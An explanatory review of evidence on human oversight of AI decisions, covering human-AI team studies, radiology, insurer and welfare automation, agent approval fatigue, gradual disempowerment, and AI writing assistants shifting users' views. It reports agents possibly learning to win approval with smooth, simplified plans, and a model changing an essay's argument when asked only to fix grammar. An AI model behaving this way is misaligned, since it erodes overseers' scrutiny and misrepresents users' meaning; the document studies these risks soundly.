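None of these results shows that a model can diagnose patients without a doctor. Physicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the written cases. In a clinic, someone has to obtain those facts by talking to the patient and deciding what to examine. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for autonomous diagnosis.

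### What happens on average

The most cited evidence on human-AI teams is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which MIT Sloan describes as covering 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports that teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than that benchmark on average, and 0.27 worse when the task was to make a decision.

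The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, teams outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This fits the formula, since a more accurate AI leaves a reviewer with fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's models, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, the averages depended on which studies were included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

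*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up that updates itself as new studies come out, covers 1,955 results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, human-AI teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The first figure is more relevant to an employer considering an AI tool for staff, and the second to one considering putting a reviewer in charge of an AI. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts much about a particular job.

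*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 average was pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since reviewers need feedback to improve, but in many real jobs they get none. A claims assessor, for example, seldom hears what happened to a claim after she approved it.

Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of test questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve. The paper attributes the gains to active questioning and error-checking. This suggests one reason some teams do better than others, since a person in conversation with an AI can draw out a better answer, while a reviewer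 given a finished recommendation can only accept or change it. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a stronger one would be harder to improve on.

### Radiologists who override an AI

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a much more encouraging study, in which radiologists overrode an AI in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. The study, at the New York health system Northwell, used a tool from the company Aidoc and covered 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Thoracic radiologists reviewed every case in which the tool and the original radiologist disagreed, and the trade outlet DOTmed reports that they sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them.

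AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* covers an earlier version of the result, which Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, a radiologist at Northwell, presented at a 2024 conference. In that version, the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the share in the later version.

The radiologists pass the formula's test on either figure. They disagreed with the AI on two per cent of the scans, or about 650. If they were right in 88.7% of these cases, they corrected about 580 of the AI's errors and introduced about 70 of their own. On the earlier figure, they corrected about 500 and introduced about 150. They could improve on a very accurate AI because they overrode so few of its correct answers, about one in 400 on the later figure.

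"Overrode" is a slightly misleading word for what the radiologists did, because in most of the disagreements they had reported a clot and the AI hadn't. The reviewers upheld the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had reported a clot, 89.8% where only the radiologist had, and 88.7% overall, so about three quarters of the disagreements must have been of the second kind. The radiologists had evidently kept searching when the AI flagged nothing, unlike many of the readers in the eye-tracking experiment.

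The nine-in-ten figure still doesn't rule out automation bias among these radiologists, because the reviewers looked only at scans where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When a radiologist accepts a wrong answer from the AI, the two agree, so the 98% of scans on which they agreed could contain any number of shared errors. The study therefore shows that the radiologists were usually right when they overrode the AI, but not what share of the AI's errors they caught, which is c in the formula.

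Disagreements also look different when radiologists haven't seen the AI's answer. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) ran an AI on existing scans from 3,316 patients and compared its output with the radiologists' reports. The two disagreed about 95 patients, and the AI was right in roughly 70 of those cases. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI had missed 23. A likely reason for the contrast with Northwell is that radiologists who see the AI's answer can correct their oversights, so the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where they have good grounds. But the studies also differed in their hospitals and reviewers.

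Two further studies support the idea that radiologists add something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied children with brittle bones. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times, though majority votes are more reliable than a lone reviewer's judgement. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) counted 43 errors by the AI alone, 29 by radiologists alone and seven by the two together. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms, while radiologists more often missed clots, so each could make up for the other's weakness.

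Radiologists may override AI less often over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 lung scans as an American health system introduced an AI. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. If, for example, 20% of the flags were false in both years, the radiologists rejected too many in the first year and too few in the second.

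Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but many other things affect survival. Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's output too little weight, so the high rejection rates may also reflect mistakes.

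To find out whether a radiologist has learned when to trust the AI or has stopped checking its readings, the hospital would have to ask other radiologists to reread some of the scans on which she and the AI agreed, without telling them the original reading.

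## How organisations move people out of decisions

Organisations set the time per case, decide what counts as good performance and choose which cases reach a person at all. Each choice can look reasonable to the manager who makes it, but together they can leave nobody with real influence over the result. For example, a radiologist who has stopped checking an AI's readings may be careless, but she also didn't choose how many scans she reads in a day.

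### From advice to no review

At the claims assessor's insurer, the change could happen in four stages.

| Stage | What the assessor does | What pushes the insurer to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Judges every claim herself, with the AI's opinion to hand | Cost and speed, since she and the AI both read the whole file |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects the AI's proposal on every claim | Rising volume and daily targets |
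| Sampling | Checks some of the claims that the AI has settled | Cost again, since hours of checking turn up few errors |
| No review | Hears about a claim only if the customer complains | |

The sequence combines evidence from different organisations, and a real one may stop halfway or skip a stage.

The first step can save a lot of time. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how three large American health insurers handle prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs from the insurer before treatment. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a system for "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization". The committee heard that a doctor or nurse would still verify the evidence, and that the system had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. Over 10,000 requests, that would save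 clinicians about 1,000 to 1,700 hours.

Cost can also lead an insurer to keep a review. CVS, another of the three insurers, postponed a plan to require authorisation less often because it judged the lost savings "too large to move forward". An insurer saves money when a check stops a payment, but when a check stops a wrongful refusal, it has to pay for both the reviewer and the claim. An insurer that needs to cut costs therefore has more reason to drop the checks that prevent wrongful refusals.

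The risk of blame also discourages the assessor from overruling the system. If she rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong, her decision to overrule the system is on record, whereas if she accepts a bad one, she shares the mistake with the system and with all the colleagues who accepted similar recommendations.

### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is the number of reviewers times the minutes each has, divided by the number of cases. Suppose the insurer has ten assessors who can each spend 400 minutes a day reviewing, for a total of 4,000 minutes, and a proper check takes five minutes.

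| Files a day | Time per file | Share of files that could get a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 min 40 s | 100% |
| 1,200 | 3 min 20 s | 67% |
| 2,400 | 1 min 40 s | 33% |
| 6,000 | 40 s | 13% |

The assessors in this example become superficial without anyone ordering them to. The insurer takes on more customers because the AI can handle them, and it doesn't hire more staff.

With 6,000 files a day, the assessors can glance at every file or check 800 properly. If a proper check finds every error, a random sample of 800 catches about 13% of them, so glancing is better only if a 40-second look catches more than that. Sampling may well be better, especially if the assessors choose the files most likely to be wrong. Sampling also helps them spot patterns, because a fault that affects one file in 200 would turn up about four times a day in the sample, and someone could then fix the cause.

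But once the insurer has fixed the common faults, the assessors may spend weeks finding almost nothing. The sample then looks like a waste of ten salaries, and a manager who cancels it will see no immediate harm. If a later update causes the software to misread a certain type of photograph, the insurer will find out from customers who complain, and many affected customers won't.

### Approval fatigue with AI agents

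AI agents create the same problem for a single user when they ask for permission to take actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. In a five-day week, the user sees on average one harmful request and 499 harmless ones, and she soon learns to approve requests by default.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Some steps in this argument have much stronger support than others.

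| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People pay less attention to repeated requests | Users' own accounts, and older research on automation |
| They fall back on shortcuts | Research on experienced developers, who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| They lose skill and no longer follow what the agent is doing | Studies of automation and of AI use in general, with mixed results |
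| Agents trained on their approvals learn to win approval more easily | Inference |

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Among the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite for that step is the EEG study of essay writers, whose analysis other researchers have challenged. Most of the research also concerns people who used AI to do a task rather than oversee it. To show that oversight itself erodes people's ability to catch an agent's errors, researchers would have to test that ability before and after months of approving the agent's work. The effect may also depend on how actively people follow the work, as it seemed to among the airline pilots.

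The last step is a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, so training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without any developer intending it. The loop is plausible because training on users' ratings produces sycophancy in a similar way, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

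The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Its answer is that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment, and it calls for research on the question.

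### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department went almost straight to the last stage with its Robodebt scheme, which used data matching and arithmetic rather than AI. The department compared the incomes that people had reported while on benefits with their annual incomes in tax records, looking for overpayments to recover. Before 2015, staff investigated the mismatches that looked most serious, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left it to the recipients to explain the mismatch.

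If a recipient didn't supply payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system spreads her A$13,000 over the whole year, calculates that she earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming, and bills her for an overpayment that never happened. An officer with her payslips would have seen the error in minutes.

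In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Cost and caseload were pressures here too. The government expected savings of more than A$1 billion, and no workforce of investigators could have handled so many cases. But the missing human check was only part of the failure. The method had no legal basis, and an officer told to apply it would have produced the same false debts by hand. The department had legal advice in 2014 that pointed to the problem. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled five times that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. It relied on averages alone until November 2019. People who reviewed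 individual cases had reached the right answer, but no one with the power to stop the scheme acted on it.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the American dispute over nH Predict, people worked alongside the tool, but the two sides disagree about how much influence it had. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older Americans.

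Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

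Potter also cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across stays, staff would have had more room in individual cases but still a strong reason to agree with the tool.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only doctors deny coverage, and they judge each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan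 a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay.

Even on this account, the tool could affect decisions it doesn't make by influencing when cases are reviewed. A patient whose case is reviewed on day 15 may lose cover earlier than one whose case is reviewed on day 25, although the same doctor applies the same criteria to both. UnitedHealth Group replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. How often they depart from the tool's suggestion would show whether they do.

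The most quoted figure in the case is a "90% error rate". The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but it could still be high enough to have harmed thousands of people who never appealed.

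A newer figure concerns a different decision, whether to admit patients to nursing facilities. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the company had reversed 99.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The admission requests dated from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023, so the figure can't measure the tool's accuracy. It does suggest that the first reviews were poor, although some appeals may have succeeded because doctors sent in new documents.

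UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that reviewers might feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" a system's recommendations, but it did not establish that automation caused the rise in refusals. According to the company's minutes, the extra refusals in tests of one model were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* said the Senate report "mischaracterizes" the company's clinical practices.

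No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to disclose documents on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. The company did not have to hand over the source code. These documents should be better evidence of what actually influenced decisions than the name on a refusal letter.

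On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) had opposed the change, which concerns whether customers can claim to have overpaid when a regulator oversees the premiums. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to turn the case into a class action and December 2027 as the date for it to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because at the September hearing the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others.

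### Who takes the blame

When a partly automated system fails, the last person in the process may take the blame for a result she could hardly have changed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the human operator absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

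In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the operator employed to watch the road was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation brings. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

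The operator did something wrong, but she was still in a moral crumple zone because her share of the blame was larger than her share of the control. Uber had designed a job that depended on long, uneventful monitoring, which Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

The claims assessor's manager notices when she rejects too many recommendations, but after a scandal an investigator would ask why she approved a bad one. The log would show her name and when she approved it. An insurer can therefore benefit from keeping an approver who has forty seconds per file, even if she catches no errors, because she can be held responsible when the system fails.

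### When fewer human checks work better

Some human checks are not worth keeping. As the formula for reviewers showed, a person who overrides a very accurate system can easily make its decisions worse, and the time she spends checking could always go to other work.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% less reading. In ordinary European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI's AI group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Most then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

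Finding more cancers is no benefit if the extra ones are harmless and dangerous ones are still missed. Sánchez describes the follow-up that addressed part of this concern by counting cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, and the trial established that the AI group was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Nobody has measured whether fewer women died, or how many were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

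MASAI removed many second readings, but a radiologist still looked at every image. In another trial that Sánchez describes, an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. Where there are too few eye specialists, people may not be screened at all without such a system.

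In both trials, researchers compared the system's results with the right answers before hospitals relied on it, a check that Robodebt lacked. A screening programme can make this comparison because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake, so it has a weaker case for removing the people who might notice it.

### Handing over decisions across a society

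*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that many separate decisions to replace people with AI, each sensible on its own, could add up to a loss of control for everyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people who are badly treated can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep people in their decisions will lose out to those that don't. As institutions come to depend less on people, they will have less reason to look after them.

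Voting and regulation could in principle correct this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same process weakens both, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens, and companies can spend their profits on shaping the law and public opinion.

The argument is theoretical. It draws on history, such as the tendency of governments funded by oil revenue to neglect their citizens, and includes no estimate of how likely the outcome is. Competition also hurts organisations that remove people too early. An insurer, for example, would lose money if its AI started paying fraudulent claims.

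A common reply is that delegation is safe as long as people can take it back. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep effective rights to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if these safeguards disappear too, and a claim that this will happen needs evidence for each step.

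An organisation can keep the right to revoke an AI system's authority to make decisions, yet become unable to use that right in practice. Suppose an insurer receives 6,000 claims a day, and each of its ten assessors needs 20 minutes to judge a claim without AI. If the insurer switched the system off, the assessors could handle 200 claims that day, and the other 5,800 customers would have to wait. The newer assessors might not know how to judge a claim at all. The insurer would need months of hiring and training before it could manage without AI.

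People may also see no reason to revoke anything. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system can shape a decision before anyone formally makes it. For example, an institution may identify who needs help by using a system to predict what each person will cost, and from then on "need" means predicted cost. Officials choose among the people the system ranks highest, and applicants see only the options it offers them. Everyone still appears to be choosing, so their loss of influence could go unnoticed. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

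AI companies quarrelled publicly in November 2026 over whether humans should hand decisions to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, and a public commitment to human control requires little of them.

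Amodei rejected the report's suggestion. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also from November 2026, he called it "absurd" to say he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a single car journey but less clear for governments and insurers, because much of their work consists of tasks repeated many thousands of times. Robodebt only divided annual incomes by 26, but for four years the Australian government used that calculation to decide who owed it money.

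## How writing with AI changes opinions and meaning

Even finishing a sentence involves choices, and an AI that drafts the claims assessor's letters makes some of those choices for her. A letter she sends may therefore misstate her view, and over time her view may shift to match the letters.

Researchers have mostly studied AI's effects on a text's meaning and on the writer's opinions separately. The evidence that AI changes a text's meaning comes from ordinary assistants, while the evidence that writing with AI changes the writer's opinions comes mainly from assistants that researchers had deliberately biased.

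### Edits that change the meaning

In an essay on self-driving cars, a student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason contradicted, and removed the "perhaps".

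In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from a human expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared embeddings of the results. The students' revisions moved the essays a little, in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions allowed only minimal edits or grammar corrections. Models told to make minimal edits still removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal.

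An embedding reflects style as well as meaning, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's conclusion changed. The evidence that conclusions changed is mainly examples like the one above. The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence, which may have led the models to do more than fix grammar. However, Abdulhai and colleagues say that including the comments reduced the drift towards a common style.

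They also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, and 27 of those had it write much of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people without AI were with theirs.

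Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose whether to rely on it. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write for them, and might have written a neutral essay without it. Participants who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without it.

People also let AI shape their judgements at work, even when they have a reputation to protect. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, but a detection tool classified 21% of its 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human-written and one AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews contained less about whether a paper was clear and more about whether others could reproduce its results. Their scores were also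 higher, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human-written reviews, although the abstract describes the gap as a full point. Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, because both kinds of review covered the same papers, but reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may be more lenient to begin with.

### What readers think of the writer

Writers often like the AI's version of their opinion better than their own. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For every proposal, the writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writers could edit the AI's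 paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

The writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time. They preferred it in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63%), and in 1,477 of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience is unlikely to explain this, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The writers had separately rated how acceptable they would find various changes to the impression they made on readers.

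| How the writer or text seemed with AI | Change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) | How acceptable writers found such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident and less angry, and were much more likely to think they were well educated (odds ratio 5.3) and well paid (odds ratio 4.4). Writers whose own paragraphs were rated near the bottom for confidence gained 18 points on that measure, while those near the top gained fewer than three.

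Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against how writers came across in their own paragraphs, not against what the writers were actually like. A hesitant paragraph can make a writer seem less sure than she is, and an AI version might correct that. Making people seem more extreme is harder to defend, because most writers said they did not want that.

These impressions affected readers' trust and opinions. In a game with real money, readers entrusted 1.56p more of a 20p stake to AI-assisted writers than to unaided writers. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than unaided paragraphs did. Both effects were largest when the AI had most changed how the writer came across. When it had changed this little, AI-assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than unaided ones.

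In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of this tendency is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI's paragraph. But the warnings were general, so writers may have known about the problem without being able to tell which sentences overstated their views.

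Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either. A more elaborate method generated several versions and used the one that a second model predicted would be closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Readers tend to find extreme texts confident and clear, so the method also removed some of what writers liked.

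These results seem to conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays. A likely reason is that the British writers had always given the AI their position, and its text then supported that position more forcefully than they had. A chatbot given an open question about money and happiness may give a balanced answer by default. In both cases the text can differ from what the writer thinks, so people can't correct for AI by assuming that it always exaggerates or always hedges.

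### Drift towards Western styles

Defaults also matter when the writer and the model draw on different cultures. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o's suggestions for completing their sentences. The first food the model suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to favour any culture.

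Indian and American essays on the same topic were more similar when the writers used AI, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. Most of this shift seems to have come from the Indian writers, who moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, while the Americans moved 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing.

For the emails, which mentioned no dishes or festivals, a computer model could identify the writer's country 83% of the time when people wrote without AI, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with it. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted writers. The AI's suggestions therefore seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

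Writers usually didn't adopt the subject the model suggested. Three of the 24 Indians writing without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 writing with it, almost the same share. AI changed the descriptions more. One Indian writing without AI about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family. An essay written with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday.

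Different people wrote those two essays, so the AI did not necessarily remove anything from the second. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays by only 118 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask the Indian writers whether they minded the result. Some may want to sound American when writing to an American employer, but the suggestions pushed them that way whether or not they wanted to.

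### When the writer's own view moves

Research on whether writing with AI changes opinions began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 prompted to argue either that it is or that it isn't. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinion towards its own side by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

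Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Science Advances published in March. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, one group wrote alone, one saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and one read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing.

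On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. People who only read the list of arguments moved less, so the arguments explain only part of the effect. The rest seems to come from writing alongside the AI. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, but that comparison is weaker because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

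The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned left on two of their topics, the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on the other two, fracking and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), a press release from Cornell University. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not.

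Most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

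Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something can lead a person to believe it. She may adjust her opinion to avoid contradicting herself, or infer what she thinks from what she has written. The arguments she has just used may also come to mind most easily when someone asks for her opinion. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

### Judging suggestions instead of forming ideas

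What people do while writing with AI may explain why they don't notice its influence. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, gave 19 people a biased assistant for the social media task, then replayed each session and asked what they had been thinking. They describe a sequence of three steps:

1. The writer pauses to think, and a suggestion appears within a second or two. She stops forming her own idea and reads it.
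2. She asks herself whether she agrees with the suggestion. If it is well written and roughly right, she often keeps it.
3. She rewords it or adds an example from her own life, which makes it feel like her own idea.

A writer using the AI assistant ends up asking "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?" Suggestions pass the first test much more easily, because many statements about social media are true and the assistant offers only those that support one side. One man planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but kept accepting criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Another rejected the suggestions but wrote counterarguments to them, so the AI still influenced what he wrote about.

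The writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything the AI suggested, but they couldn't control which ideas it offered. If each suggestion seems fair on its own, a warning about bias may give a writer no reason to reject any of them.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with AI took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They spent an estimated 40 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 3.97 times the odds of covering that topic overall and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in the text they typed themselves.

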